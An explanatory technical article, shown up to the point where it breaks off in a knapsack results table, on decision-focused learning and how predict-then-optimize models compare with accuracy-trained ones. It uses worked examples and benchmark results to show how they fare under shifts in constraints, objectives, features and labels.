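# Robustness of decision-focused models to distribution shift and adversarial data

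## What is decision-focused learning, and what can change after training?

Decision-focused learning (DFL) trains a predictive model for the quality of the decisions that result when its predictions are fed into an optimization problem. For example, a delivery company planning a trip does not know the afternoon's traffic, but it can predict the travel time on each road from the weather, the hour and the day of the week. It then gives the predictions to a solver, a program that finds the quickest route. Researchers call this pipeline predict-then-optimize. It is used when a plan depends on numbers that nobody has observed yet, as in power generation, inventory and investment. The traditional approach trains the model to predict as accurately as possible, and only then optimizes.

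Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, note that most tests of DFL keep the set of permitted decisions the same in training and in use, although resource limits, policies and risk controls often change it after deployment. Data also change, and people sometimes tamper with them. To find out whether such changes harm a predictor trained for one kind of decision more than one trained only for accuracy, we need a measure of decision quality and a list of the things that can change.

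### From predictions to decisions

Suppose three routes lead to the customer, and today they would take 30, 34 and 45 minutes. The company has to choose before it knows this. Here are two predictions it might work from (all numbers invented):

| | Highway | Ring road | Downtown | Mean squared error | Choice | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True times | 30 | 34 | 45 | | Highway | |
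| Prediction A | 50 | 53 | 60 | 328.7 | Highway | 0 |
| Prediction B | 33 | 32 | 45 | 4.3 | Ring road | 4 |

Prediction A is off by at least 15 minutes on every route, but the van still takes the best one. Prediction B is nearly right, but its small errors reverse the order of the two best routes, so the van takes the wrong one.

In general, write $c$ for the vector of true costs, $\hat c$ for the predicted costs, $z$ for a decision and $S$ for the set of decisions that the constraints allow. The optimization problem that receives the predictions is the downstream problem. When its objective is linear, the solver returns

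$$z^*(\hat c) \in \arg\min_{z \in S} \hat c^\top z .$$

Two-stage learning trains the predictor for accuracy alone, usually by minimizing the mean squared error (MSE), $\frac{1}{n}\lVert \hat c - c\rVert^2$ for $n$ predicted costs, and leaves the downstream problem out of training. DFL trains the predictor to reduce regret, the extra cost of the chosen decision over the best one, with both priced at the true costs:

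$$\text{Regret}(\hat c, c) = c^\top z^*(\hat c) - c^\top z^*(c).$$

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, introduced this quantity as a training loss under the name SPO loss. To compare problems of different sizes, researchers divide the total regret over a test set by the total optimal cost. Tang and Khalil (2022), in *PyEPO*, an open-source library of DFL methods, define this normalized regret as

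$$\frac{\sum_i \text{Regret}(\hat c_i, c_i)}{\sum_i \lvert c_i^\top z^*(c_i)\rvert},$$

and most authors give it in percent. If the company loses 4 minutes on a day when the best route takes 30, and nothing on a day when it takes 50, its normalized regret over the two days is 4/80, or 5%. The same measure works for problems that maximize something, with the sign of the regret reversed. The commonest of these in the DFL literature is the knapsack problem, in which one picks the most valuable set of items that fits within a capacity.

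Elmachtoub and Grigas use a small regression to show why the two kinds of training produce different predictors. Their data are twenty observations of two routes whose costs are curved functions of a single feature, but the predictor can use only straight lines. The least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the decision maker takes the wrong route for every feature value between that crossing and the true one. The lines that minimize regret look nothing like the data, but they choose the right route at all twenty points. Any pair of lines does equally well if they cross between 0.8 and 0.9 on the feature axis and the right route has the lower predicted cost on each side.

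DFL helps in this example because straight lines cannot follow a curve. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) explains that with a linear objective, the best decision depends only on the average cost given the features. A model that predicted this average correctly would make the best possible decisions from those features, whatever loss it was trained on. DFL has an advantage when the model class does not contain the true relationship and some errors are unavoidable, because it shifts those errors to where they harm decisions least. When the class does contain the true relationship, Liu adds, training on regret can be less efficient because it discards much of the information in the data.

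### Why regret needs a stand-in

Most predictors learn by gradient descent, which works out how the loss responds to a tiny change in each model parameter and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. For a model with parameters $\theta$, the chain rule splits the response of the regret into three factors:

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{Regret}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial\, \text{Regret}}{\partial z^*(\hat c)} \cdot \frac{\partial z^*(\hat c)}{\partial \hat c} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat c}{\partial \theta}.$$

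The middle factor causes the trouble. If prediction B's highway time falls from 33 minutes to 32.9, the solver still picks the ring road and the regret is still 4. The regret drops to 0 only when the predicted time falls below 32. So the gradient is zero on either side of the tie at 32 minutes and undefined at the tie. The same holds for every linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. It always has an optimal solution at a corner, or vertex, of its feasible region, and there are finitely many corners, so a continuous range of predictions leads to a finite list of decisions. Averaging over many training examples does not help, because a sum of step functions is also a step function.

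A surrogate loss replaces regret during training with a quantity that varies more smoothly and still reflects the quality of the decision. The best known is SPO+, which Elmachtoub and Grigas derived by a chain of upper bounds on the regret:

$$L_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c, c) = \max_{z \in S}\,(c - 2\hat c)^\top z + 2\hat c^\top z^*(c) - c^\top z^*(c).$$

This loss is convex in the prediction and never smaller than the regret. For prediction B, the loss is 6 and the regret is 4. For prediction A, the loss is 0 despite errors of fifteen to twenty minutes. The loss also has a usable subgradient, $2\left(z^*(c) - z^*(2\hat c - c)\right)$. For prediction B, the subgradient is $(2, -2, 0)$, so a training step lowers the predicted time for the highway, raises it for the ring road and leaves it unchanged for the downtown route.

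Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimizing SPO+ also minimizes regret if the distribution of costs is fully known, continuous, and symmetric about its mean. The guarantee doesn't cover travel times on a congested road, because occasional long delays make their distribution asymmetric.

Several other methods appear in the experiments on robustness, and they get round the zero gradient in different ways.

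The perturbed Fenchel-Young loss (PFYL) comes from *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (Berthet, Blondel and colleagues, 2020). It adds random noise to the predicted costs, averages the solver's answers, and compares the average with the best decision under the true costs. The average changes smoothly with the predicted costs because a small change in them slightly changes how often the solver picks each route.

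Blackbox differentiation (DBB) solves the problem once with the predicted costs and once with those costs shifted a set distance in a direction given by the loss, then uses the difference between the two solutions as a gradient. Tang and Khalil point out that the function it minimizes is not convex, so training may settle in a poor local minimum.

LAVA, introduced in *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems* (Berden, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025), needs no solver during training. It uses the truly optimal decision and its neighboring vertices, which can be computed beforehand. In a minimization problem, it penalizes a prediction for each neighbor whose predicted objective value does not exceed that of the optimal decision by at least a small margin.

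Differentiable solver layers suit problems whose solution changes smoothly with the predictions, such as a portfolio with a quadratic penalty on risk. They differentiate the equations that hold at the optimum. The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) describes the two general tools of this kind, OptNet and cvxpylayers. It also describes how to use such layers on linear problems by adding a small quadratic term to the objective during training and removing it afterwards.

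Lee and colleagues also propose PEAR, a method that takes the plain prediction error and filters out the part that cannot affect the decision, given the constraints that hold with equality at the optimum.

SPO+ needs the true costs of past cases, while PFYL and LAVA need only the decision that would have been best in each case. An error in a recorded cost therefore affects LAVA only if it changes which decision looks best in hindsight.

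### What can change

A predict-then-optimize pipeline predicts costs from features, then uses those predictions with an objective and constraints to choose a decision. The true costs determine the decision's regret. Something can change at every step, and the labels (the recorded true costs used to train the predictor) can be wrong before the pipeline runs.

| What changes | Example | Chance or adversary | When |
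|---|---|---|---|
| Features | A predictor trained on summer weather runs through the winter; someone feeds it false sensor readings | Either | After training; an adversary can also alter the training inputs |
| Relation of features to costs | New drainage means that rain no longer slows the ring road | Usually chance | After training |
| Constraints | A bridge closes to trucks | Circumstance or the operator's own choice | After training |
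| Objective | The company starts to count fuel as well as time | The operator's own choice | After training |
| Recorded labels | A faulty clock logs wrong travel times; someone falsifies the log | Either | Before training |
| True outcomes | Traffic turns out worse than forecast; an opponent blocks the road that the van has taken | Either | After training, and for an opponent after the decision too |

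Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The features can change, or their relation to the costs can. The statistical size of a shift is a poor guide to how much it harms decisions. Liu gives the example of two routes, one with a fixed cost of 1 and one whose cost depends on a feature $x$ and exceeds 1 when $x$ is below about 1. Adding 5 to the uncertain cost wherever $x<1$ makes the data look very different by any standard measure of distance between distributions. Yet the best choice stays the same for every $x$, because the route whose cost rose was already the worse one. A very small shift can do real damage if it reverses the order of two routes that were nearly tied.

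A constraint shift changes which decisions are allowed but not how costs arise. Lee and colleagues test three such shifts. They swap the start and destination of a route across a grid, cut the capacity of a knapsack from 0.5 to 0.3, and enlarge the set of allowed portfolios by permitting bets on falling prices after training with purchases only. In all such cases the solver receives the new constraints, so its decision is always feasible, and the only question is whether the old predictions still rank the new options well. Predicting the constraints themselves is a different and harder problem because a wrong prediction can produce an infeasible plan. Mandi and colleagues leave this case out of their survey for that reason.

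If the objective changes after training, the same predictions are used for a decision the model wasn't trained to support. For example, if a route planner that minimized only travel time must now also account for fuel, the solver may have to compare routes that were never contenders under the old objective.

Label noise is random or systematic error in the values recorded as true. Random errors partly cancel over many examples. Someone who falsifies records can choose errors that don't cancel, and can concentrate a limited number of changes on examples where the best decisions are nearly tied, because each change has the most effect there.

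The true outcomes can also change after the decision has been made. Adversarial label drift is the worst such change within a fixed budget. In ordinary training, the second term of the regret formula, $c^\top z^*(c)$, is a constant that can be dropped because predictions don't affect it. Liu notes that this term can't be dropped when an adversary picks the costs in response to the decision, because the best achievable cost then depends on the decision too.

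### Two meanings of "degrades more"

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a change raises one model's normalized regret from 4% to 10% and another's from 15% to 20%. Measured by the increase in regret, the first model degrades more (6 points versus 5), but it still ends with half the regret of the second.

The final level of regret matters when choosing a model for the changed conditions, and here the first model is the better choice. The rise matters when judging how far to trust a regret figure measured before deployment. The models differ more sharply in relative terms, since the first model's regret grew 2.5-fold and the second's by a third. A predictor with low initial regret will tend to look fragile by this measure, and decision-focused training aims for low initial regret. A claim that DFL is more or less robust than two-stage learning therefore means little unless the measure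 is stated.

A rise in normalized regret after the constraints change can be hard to interpret, because regret is divided by the optimal objective value, which can also change. If the best load of a knapsack is worth 100, a loss of 5 is a normalized regret of 5%. If the capacity is then reduced so that the best load is worth only 60, the same loss is a normalized regret of 8.3%. The final normalized regrets of two models tested under the same new constraints can still be compared, because both are divided by the same value.

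Some regret is also unavoidable. Liu shows that even a perfect forecast of the average cost leaves some expected regret when costs vary at random. Suppose the ring road always takes 34 minutes, while the highway takes 20 or 40 with equal chance, and the features don't help predict which. The highway is the better choice because it averages 30 minutes, but on half the days it takes 6 minutes longer than the ring road, so the expected regret is 3 minutes. A poor predictor that always picks the ring road has an expected regret of 7 minutes. If the highway instead takes 10 or 50 minutes with equal chance, its average is still 30 and it is still the better choice, but the two expected regrets rise to 8 and 12 minutes. Both increase by 5 minutes although neither predictor has become worse, and the gap between them is still 4 minutes.

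## Why might training for one decision make a predictor fragile?

The delivery company also makes a short trip that actually takes 5 minutes by the highway, 7 by the ring road and 10 through downtown. The table compares two possible predictions of these times, again with invented numbers. The squared errors are sums over the three routes.

| | Highway | Ring road | Downtown | Squared error | Regret, all roads open | Regret, highway closed |
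|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True times | 5 | 7 | 10 | | | |
| Decision-focused prediction | 2 | 9 | 8 | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| Accurate prediction | 6.2 | 6 | 10 | 2.44 | 2 | 0 |

With all roads open, the less accurate, decision-focused prediction again gives the better decision, sending the van down the highway while the accurate prediction sends it along the ring road. Then roadworks close the highway, making the ring road the best route. The decision-focused prediction is 8 minutes for downtown and 9 for the ring road, so the van goes through downtown and actually takes 10 minutes instead of 7. The accurate prediction still ranks the ring road first, so the van would take the best route.

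Decision-focused training on this trip would never correct the swapped order, because the regret is 0 as long as the highway has the lowest predicted time, whatever the other two predictions are. SPO+ would not correct it either. For a choice between routes, the SPO+ loss is zero once the best route's predicted lead over each other route is at least half its true lead. The highway's true leads are 2 and 5 minutes and its predicted leads are 7 and 6, so the loss is zero and training stops. Training on squared error would continue, lowering the ring road's predicted time and raising downtown's.

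The problem is less severe than it looks from a single trip, because a predictor learns from many days. When a crash blocks the highway, the best route is either the ring road or downtown, so decision-focused training teaches the predictor how those two rank. The predictor may still misjudge comparisons that rarely or never affected the decision in the training data.

*Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) identifies exactly which comparisons matter in linear programs. A planner who knows the set of possible costs can be sure of finding the best decision only if the measurements, combined with that knowledge, cover every direction in cost space that can change the optimal solution. These directions are the span of the differences between solutions that are each optimal for some costs in the set, so they depend on the constraints.

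Suppose the highway always takes 4 to 8 minutes, the ring road 6 to 12 and downtown 9 to 12. Downtown is never the fastest route while the highway is open, so a planner can choose the fastest route by measuring only the difference between the highway and ring road times. If the highway closes, the choice depends on the difference between the ring road and downtown times, and the old measurement is of little use. Bennouna and colleagues' result is about which data to collect, and it holds for any estimation method. But in most predict-then-optimize problems, the data already include the costs of all the options, and decision-focused training leaves part of that information unused.

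### Which errors get no training signal

Lee and colleagues show exactly what goes unused when the objective is curved. Their downstream problem is

$$\min_z\ \phi(z) + \hat c^\top z \quad \text{subject to} \quad Az = b,\ \ Gz \le h,$$

where $\phi$ is a known convex function, such as the penalty on risk in a portfolio. Regret now compares values of the whole objective, $\phi(z) + c^\top z$. An active constraint is one that holds with equality at the optimal decision and so limits it. Let $J$ be the matrix with one row for each active constraint. The theorem needs three assumptions:

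- The objective is strictly convex, meaning that its matrix of second derivatives at the optimum, $H$, is positive definite.
- The rows of $J$ are linearly independent.
- Every active inequality has a positive multiplier, so relaxing it slightly would improve the objective.

Together they ensure that a small change in the predicted costs does not change which constraints are active. Near the optimum, we can therefore treat the active constraints as equations and ignore the rest. The optimal decision satisfies $\nabla\phi(z^*) + \hat c + J^\top y = 0$, where $y$ holds the multipliers. If the predicted costs change by $d\hat c$, the decision and the multipliers change by $dz$ and $dy$, with

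$$H\,dz + J^\top dy = -d\hat c, \qquad J\,dz = 0.$$

The second equation keeps the decision on the active constraints. Eliminating $dy$ gives $dz = -P_H\, d\hat c$, where

$$P_H = H^{-1} - H^{-1}J^\top (J H^{-1} J^\top)^{-1} J H^{-1}.$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of the regret with respect to the prediction is $-P_H(\nabla\phi(z^*) + c)$. The optimality condition lets us replace $\nabla\phi(z^*) + c$ with $-(\hat c - c) - J^\top y$. Multiplying out shows that $P_H J^\top = 0$, so the multipliers disappear and

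$$\nabla_{\hat c}\,\text{Regret} = P_H(\hat c - c).$$

The gradient of the squared error is the prediction error $\hat c - c$ itself, up to a constant factor. So the regret gradient is the accuracy gradient passed through a filter, and the filter has two parts:

$$P_H = \left[I - H^{-1}J^\top (J H^{-1} J^\top)^{-1} J\right] H^{-1}.$$

The factor $H^{-1}$ rescales the error by the curvature of the objective, enlarging it in flat directions, where a small mistake about costs moves the decision a long way. The bracket then projects the result onto the tangent space, the directions in which the decision can move without leaving an active constraint. This removes any error of the form $J^\top v$, which Lee and colleagues call a normal component. These errors get no training signal, and the regret does not limit their size as long as the same constraints stay active.

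For example, suppose the objective is $\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2 + c^\top z$ with three variables, and the only constraint is that they sum to 1. Then $H$ is the identity matrix, $J = (1,1,1)$, and the filter subtracts the average error from each of the three errors. The regret is half the sum of the squares of the results.

| Prediction error | Squared error | After the filter | Regret with the constraint | Regret without it |
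|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 3) | 27 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 13.5 |
| (4, 1, 1) | 18 | (2, −1, −1) | 3 | 9 |

If a predictor overestimates every cost by 3, the best way to divide a fixed total does not change, so the error is harmless. Without the fixed-total constraint, the best decision is $z = -c$, so the same error makes every component of the decision 3 too low, and the regret is half the full squared error. Decision-focused training with the constraint would select the predictor with error (3, 3, 3), while accuracy training would select the one with error (4, 1, 1). If the constraint is dropped, the predictor with error (4, 1, 1) becomes the better one.

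Many other changes to the constraints would not cause this harm. If the variables had to sum to 2 instead of 1, $J$ would be the same and the error (3, 3, 3) would still cause no regret. Adding another equation, such as $z_1 = 0$, leaves fewer directions free, so the regret cannot rise. The harm occurs when the new constraints let the optimum move in a direction that the old ones blocked.

Closing the highway tightens the constraints, but it also frees such a direction. While the highway is open and fastest, the rule that no route can carry negative traffic keeps traffic on the ring road and downtown at zero. Once the highway closes, the van has to take one of them, so the order of their predicted times starts to matter.

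### What changes in linear programs

A linear objective has no curvature, so $H$ is zero and the formula fails. The active constraints at a vertex also usually leave no free direction to project onto. Lee and colleagues therefore smooth the objective with the small quadratic term mentioned earlier, here $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2$, when they train PEAR on linear problems. This makes $H = \lambda I$ and lets the solver divide the trip between routes.

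With two routes, the smoothed solver splits the trip only if their predicted times differ by less than $\lambda$, which Lee and colleagues set to 0.1. The accurate prediction in the first table has the highway and the ring road 0.2 minutes apart, so the smoothed solver puts the whole trip on the ring road, and the gradient is zero although the regret is 2.

*Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem more generally. Smoothing removes the jump where the decision switches, but the derivative stays near zero away from that point, so training can stall while regret is still above zero. The paper recommends minimizing a surrogate loss such as SPO+ even when the smoothed regret has a gradient, because the surrogate's gradient does not shrink toward zero in the same way.

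Lee and colleagues' remedy is normal injection, which feeds part of the discarded error back into training. Write $g$ for the filtered error and $n$ for the part that the filter removed. The update becomes

$$g_{\text{inj}} = g + \beta\,\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert n\rVert}\, n, \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1.$$

For the error (4, 1, 1) above, $g$ is (2, −1, −1) and $n$ is (2, 2, 2). With normal injection at $\beta = 0.1$, the update is about (2.14, −0.86, −0.86), so training now slowly reduces the average error as well. In effect, this mixes in a little accuracy training. But for the error (3, 3, 3), $g$ is zero, so the added term is also zero and normal injection can't correct the error.

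Lee and colleagues introduced injection to stabilize training, and tested it on two standard problems, finding the shortest path across a 5×5 grid and filling a knapsack from 100 items. The true costs are a polynomial function of the features and the predictor is linear, so the costs are harder to predict at higher degrees. At degree 8, regret on the knapsack fell from 0.477% without injection to 0.406% with $\beta = 0.05$, but rose to 0.653% with $\beta = 0.5$. On the shortest path, training without injection did as well as any setting. The amount of smoothing mattered more there, with a regret of 9.4% for $\lambda = 0.01$, 4.2% for 0.1 and 6.9% for 1. All these comparisons used the training constraints, so it is unknown whether injection protects a predictor when the constraints change.

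### How much error remains uncorrected

The same benchmarks show how much prediction error the different methods leave behind. These are the results at degree 2, where the costs are simple enough for a linear predictor to be quite accurate:

| Training method | Shortest path: regret (%) | Shortest path: MSE of predictions | Knapsack: regret (%) | Knapsack: MSE of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
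| MSE | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| SPO+ | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 4.59 |
| PFYL | 0.18 | 1.78 | 0.51 | 8.97 |
| DBB | 0.51 | 0.10 | 1.85 | 12.07 |
| LAVA | 0.10 | 1.16 | 0.44 | 10.97 |
| PEAR | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 2.54 |

On the shortest-path problem, LAVA and PEAR have the same regret under the training constraints, but LAVA's prediction error is about a hundred times larger. Measuring only that regret would not distinguish the two predictors, but their performance differs clearly when Lee and colleagues change the route. On the knapsack problem, SPO+ has slightly lower regret than accuracy training, but its prediction error is about 25 times larger.

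Some of this error would be harmless under any constraints. Liu notes that multiplying all the predicted costs of a linear problem by the same positive number never changes the decision. On the grid, every permitted route between opposite corners has eight edges, so adding the same amount to each edge's predicted cost doesn't change the chosen route either, even if the trip runs between the other two corners. The prediction error therefore overstates the danger, which depends on how much of the error affects the comparisons a new problem will rely on.

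### The capacity argument

The case against DFL so far assumes that accuracy training produces an accurate predictor, which it can't do if the model is too simple. Such a model has to get some costs wrong, and with accuracy training, as with DFL, the training data determines which ones.

Elmachtoub and Grigas showed that a least-squares line can fit the data closely and still put the switch between two routes in the wrong place. In Liu's two-route example, the least-squares line puts the switch at a feature value of 4 instead of about 1, and much of its good fit comes from values above 4, where the choice is clear anyway. A model trained for accuracy can use its limited capacity to reduce errors that don't affect any decision, and then it makes poor decisions even before the distribution shifts.

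In *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) compared least squares with SPO+ on a 5×5 grid, generating its 40 edge costs from five features through a degree-5 polynomial. Least squares had lower regret when the model included all the right polynomial terms. When the model was a plain linear function of the features, SPO+ did better, though even the best linear model could still make bad decisions. With a flexible kernel model, which can approximate many curved functions, least squares again had lower regret, and its regret approached zero as the data grew.

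Hu and colleagues attribute the advantage of least squares to its use of information that regret minimization discards. In their simplest example, the best decision changes when a single feature crosses a threshold. Every threshold between two neighboring observations gives the same decisions on the training data, so minimizing regret can't distinguish them. Least squares also uses the size of each cost, which helps locate the threshold. In simulations with up to $n = 2{,}048$ observations, its regret fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$, compared with $1/n^{2/3}$ for direct regret minimization.

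*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares the chances of a large regret under two methods when the objective is nonlinear. Decision-focused learning (DFL) makes a large regret less likely if the model is sufficiently wrong, while fitting by maximum likelihood and then optimizing does so if the model is nearly right. Earlier theory favored DFL as soon as the model was wrong at all, which is almost always the case in practice.

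These comparisons use the same data distribution in training and testing. When the distribution of features shifts, a simple model trained for accuracy can also fail badly. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) analyze the worst case in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the model class contains a predictor that is never off by more than 0.1, so its squared error never exceeds 0.01, and no input is more than 25 times as common in use as in training. Even with unlimited training data, least squares can still have a squared error of almost 0.25 in use.

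This happens if the class also contains a predictor that is perfect on 96% of the training cases and off by just under 0.5 on the other 4%. Its average squared error in training is just below 0.01, so least squares picks it. If all the cases in deployment come from that 4%, this average is about 25 times as large. Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification. They give a regression method that avoids it by comparing candidate predictors only on inputs where their predictions differ considerably.

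*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains that maximum likelihood has the same problem when the model class is too simple. The method finds the best fit for the training inputs, which can be very different from the best fit for later inputs. The problem goes away if the class contains the true relationship. In that case, according to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023), no other method has a better worst-case guarantee when only the inputs shift.

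A predictor trained for accuracy is a safe general-purpose tool only if its model is good enough. Hu and colleagues note that its output can at least help a planner explore "what happens if we changed our constraints". A decision-focused prediction can't help with this where training has left the costs undetermined.

### What the two arguments predict

The projection argument concerns errors that decision-focused training leaves uncorrected, and the capacity argument concerns errors that a simple model can't avoid. They lead to different expectations for each type of change:

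| What changes | Projection argument | Capacity argument |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | DFL loses more if the new decision depends on comparisons that training ignored, and not otherwise | With a simple model, DFL keeps its lead if the new decision depends on much the same comparisons; otherwise either can win |
| Objective | The same as for constraints | The same as for constraints |
| Features | DFL loses more only where new inputs bring rarely chosen options into contention | With a simple model, either can fail; with a good one, accuracy training should hold up better |
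| Relation of features to costs | No extra loss for DFL | Both have learned an outdated relation, and neither has a general advantage |
| Recorded labels | DFL filters out label errors that do not affect the decision | DFL helps if the model is simple; with a good model, accuracy training makes better use of each label |
| True outcomes after the decision | No extra loss for DFL | The model with better decisions has a head start, but nothing protects it from an adversary |

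The projection argument implies no extra loss when only the relation between features and costs changes. The solver receives the same predictions and constraints as before, so it makes the same decisions, and errors that didn't affect those decisions still don't. If two predictors both led the solver to choose the highway before rain began to slow it, they still do, and the loss is the same for both. The same holds if an opponent changes the costs after the van has left.

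A new objective, however, can make the decision-focused model choose the wrong route. Suppose the company starts to count a highway toll that it values at 3 minutes. The true costs in the first table become 8, 7 and 10, so the ring road is now best. The decision-focused prediction becomes 5, 9 and 8, which still favors the highway, so the company loses the equivalent of 1 minute. The accurate prediction becomes 9.2, 6 and 10 and picks the ring road. Before the toll, the decision-focused model predicted that the highway was 7 minutes faster than the ring road, when it was only 2 minutes faster, but the size of that lead did not affect the choice of route.

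Both arguments can hold for the same predictor. With a simple model, DFL may start with much lower regret than accuracy training and still have lower regret after the constraints change, even though its regret rises more. With a better model, this advantage shrinks, but the uncorrected errors can remain, as they did at degree 2 in Lee and colleagues' benchmarks. DFL should therefore do worst relative to accuracy training when the model is good and the constraints or objective change, and best when the model is crude and the decision stays the same.

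## What happens when the constraints change?

Lee and colleagues tested three constraint shifts. For routes and portfolios, accuracy training had the lowest regret under the new constraints. For the knapsack, the result depended on how much the capacity changed and how well the model could fit the data. PEAR, Lee and colleagues' own method, usually did best among the decision-focused methods.

The predictors for the routes and the knapsack are linear. They turn 5 features into the costs of 40 streets or the values of 100 items, but the true numbers follow a curve:

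$$c_j = \left(\frac{(Bx)_j/\sqrt{5} + 3}{3.5}\right)^{\text{deg}} + 1 .$$

Here $x$ holds the features, and $B$ is a random matrix of zeros and ones that determines which features affect which cost. A higher degree makes the cost curve bend more sharply. When $(Bx)_j/\sqrt{5}$ goes from 0 to 1, the cost rises from 1.7 to 2.3 at degree 2, and from 1.3 to 3.9 at degree 8. Each method had 1,000 training cases and 500 test cases, and the results are averages over 5 random seeds.

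### A new direction across the grid

In training, the trip runs from the top left corner of a 5×5 grid of junctions to the bottom right, and every street leads right or down. In the test, the trip runs from the bottom left to the top right, and the vertical streets lead up. The table gives normalized regret in percent.

| Training method | Degree 2, old trip | Degree 2, new trip | Degree 8, old trip | Degree 8, new trip |
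|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.14 | 0.14 | 15.4 | 14.0 |
| SPO+ | 0.12 | 9.38 | 4.4 | 43.4 |
| PFYL | 0.18 | 9.38 | 5.2 | 32.3 |
| DBB | 0.51 | 3.59 | 14.8 | 31.1 |
| LAVA | 0.10 | 16.84 | 6.2 | 123.4 |
| PEAR | 0.10 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 21.4 |

Accuracy training did no worse on the new trip than on the old one, so the new trip is not harder in itself. The decision-focused predictors did worse because what they had learned did not suit the new trip. At degree 8, LAVA's routes cost more than twice as much as the best ones. At degree 2, where a linear model can be almost exact, SPO+ had slightly less regret than accuracy training on the old trip but 67 times as much on the new one.

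The test's implications for real travel depend on how it assigns the 40 predicted costs to the 40 streets of the new trip. Lee and colleagues do not describe this step, and neither does the README of their code, which FinJun published as *PEAR*. The results rule out that the predictions ended up on different streets from their true costs, because accuracy training would then have failed too, and its regret at degree 2 is still 0.14%. They also rule out that the test mirrored the predictions and the true costs along with the grid, because the new trip would then be equivalent to the old one and no method's regret would have changed.

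Each prediction still belongs to its own true cost, but the permitted routes now combine those costs differently. Presumably, every street keeps its cost and the van drives the vertical ones in the opposite direction. Real life is harder because a street's cost can depend on the direction of travel. Morning traffic into a city can be heavy while the opposite lanes are empty, and a predictor trained on one direction would have no data on the other, however low its training loss.

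### Why the old trip teaches so little about the new one

A single block of the grid, with a street along each side, is enough to show the problem. All numbers in this example are invented. The old trip goes from the top left to the bottom right and can take either the top and right streets or the left and bottom streets. The new trip goes from the bottom left to the top right and can take either the left and top streets or the bottom and right streets.

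| | Top | Right | Left | Bottom | Old: top + right | Old: left + bottom | New: left + top | New: bottom + right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| Prediction | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The prediction is 3 too high for the top street and 3 too low for the right street. On the old trip the two errors cancel, and both routes have the right total. On the new trip the errors fall on different routes, so the van takes the bottom and right streets, for a total of 11 instead of 7.

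The full grid has 16 blocks. For each block, the old trip depends on the cost of the top and right streets minus the cost of the left and bottom streets. Adding or subtracting these numbers for the blocks between any two old routes gives the difference in cost between them, so the 40 predicted costs affect the old trip only through 16 numbers. The new trip depends on 16 other numbers, the cost of each block's left and top streets minus the cost of its bottom and right streets. Even if every street keeps its cost, the old 16 numbers alone don't determine the difference in cost between any two new routes.

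More data on the old trip would not fill this gap. Xu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Identification in Predict-Then-Optimize Learning*, prove that the SPO+ loss does not change when an error shifts the cost of every permitted decision by the same amount, whatever the distribution of costs. On the grid, such errors span 24 of the 40 dimensions of the cost vector. PFYL and LAVA also only compare permitted routes with each other, so these errors do not affect them either.

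PEAR is the exception because it uses normal injection, which Lee and colleagues set to a strength of 0.1 in all the linear tests. Normal injection probably explains much of PEAR's low regret on the new trip at degree 2, though they did not report results for that trip without it.

Lee and colleagues suggest that existing DFL methods "memorize optimal paths rather than learning transferable cost structure". They are right that the methods don't learn transferable cost structure, but "memorize" is misleading. The low regret on the old trip was measured on test cases outside the training data, and a linear predictor with five features has only about 240 adjustable numbers, far too few to store the best routes of 1,000 days. These predictors learned how the features change the comparison between routes for the old trip, which helps on new days but not on a new trip.

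If this explanation is right, predictors with larger errors in individual street costs should do worse on the new trip, and they mostly do. At degree 8, the prediction errors are 4.6 for MSE, 5.2 for PEAR, 5.6 for PFYL, 5.7 for DBB, 6.2 for SPO+ and 7.9 for LAVA. Ranking the methods by regret on the new trip gives the same order, except that PFYL and DBB, which are nearly tied on both measures, swap places.

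PFYL doesn't fit the pattern at degree 2, where its prediction error was nearly six times that of SPO+ but its regret on the new trip was the same. PFYL learns only from the best decisions, so its predictions need not be on the same scale as the true costs. Part of its error may just be a wrong overall scale, which doesn't affect regret on any trip.

Even so, the best method's regret of 14% is poor. SPO+ reached 4.4% on the trip it was trained for, and since the new trip has the same shape, retraining on it should give about the same regret. The training set records the cost of every street, so no new data are needed. Accuracy training is the better choice here if the company can neither retrain when the trip changes nor train for several trips at once.

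### A smaller or larger knapsack

In the second test, Lee and colleagues trained the predictors with a capacity of 0.5, meaning half the total weight of the items, and then changed the capacity to 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. The item weights are known, so only the values need predicting. The table again gives normalized regret in percent.

| Training method | Degree 2: 0.3 | Degree 2: 0.5 (training) | Degree 2: 0.9 | Degree 8: 0.3 | Degree 8: 0.5 (training) | Degree 8: 0.9 |
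|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 4.25 | 2.29 | 2.73 |
| SPO+ | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 1.98 | 0.76 | 3.07 |
| PFYL | 0.61 | 0.51 | 5.11 | 2.66 | 1.06 | 3.31 |
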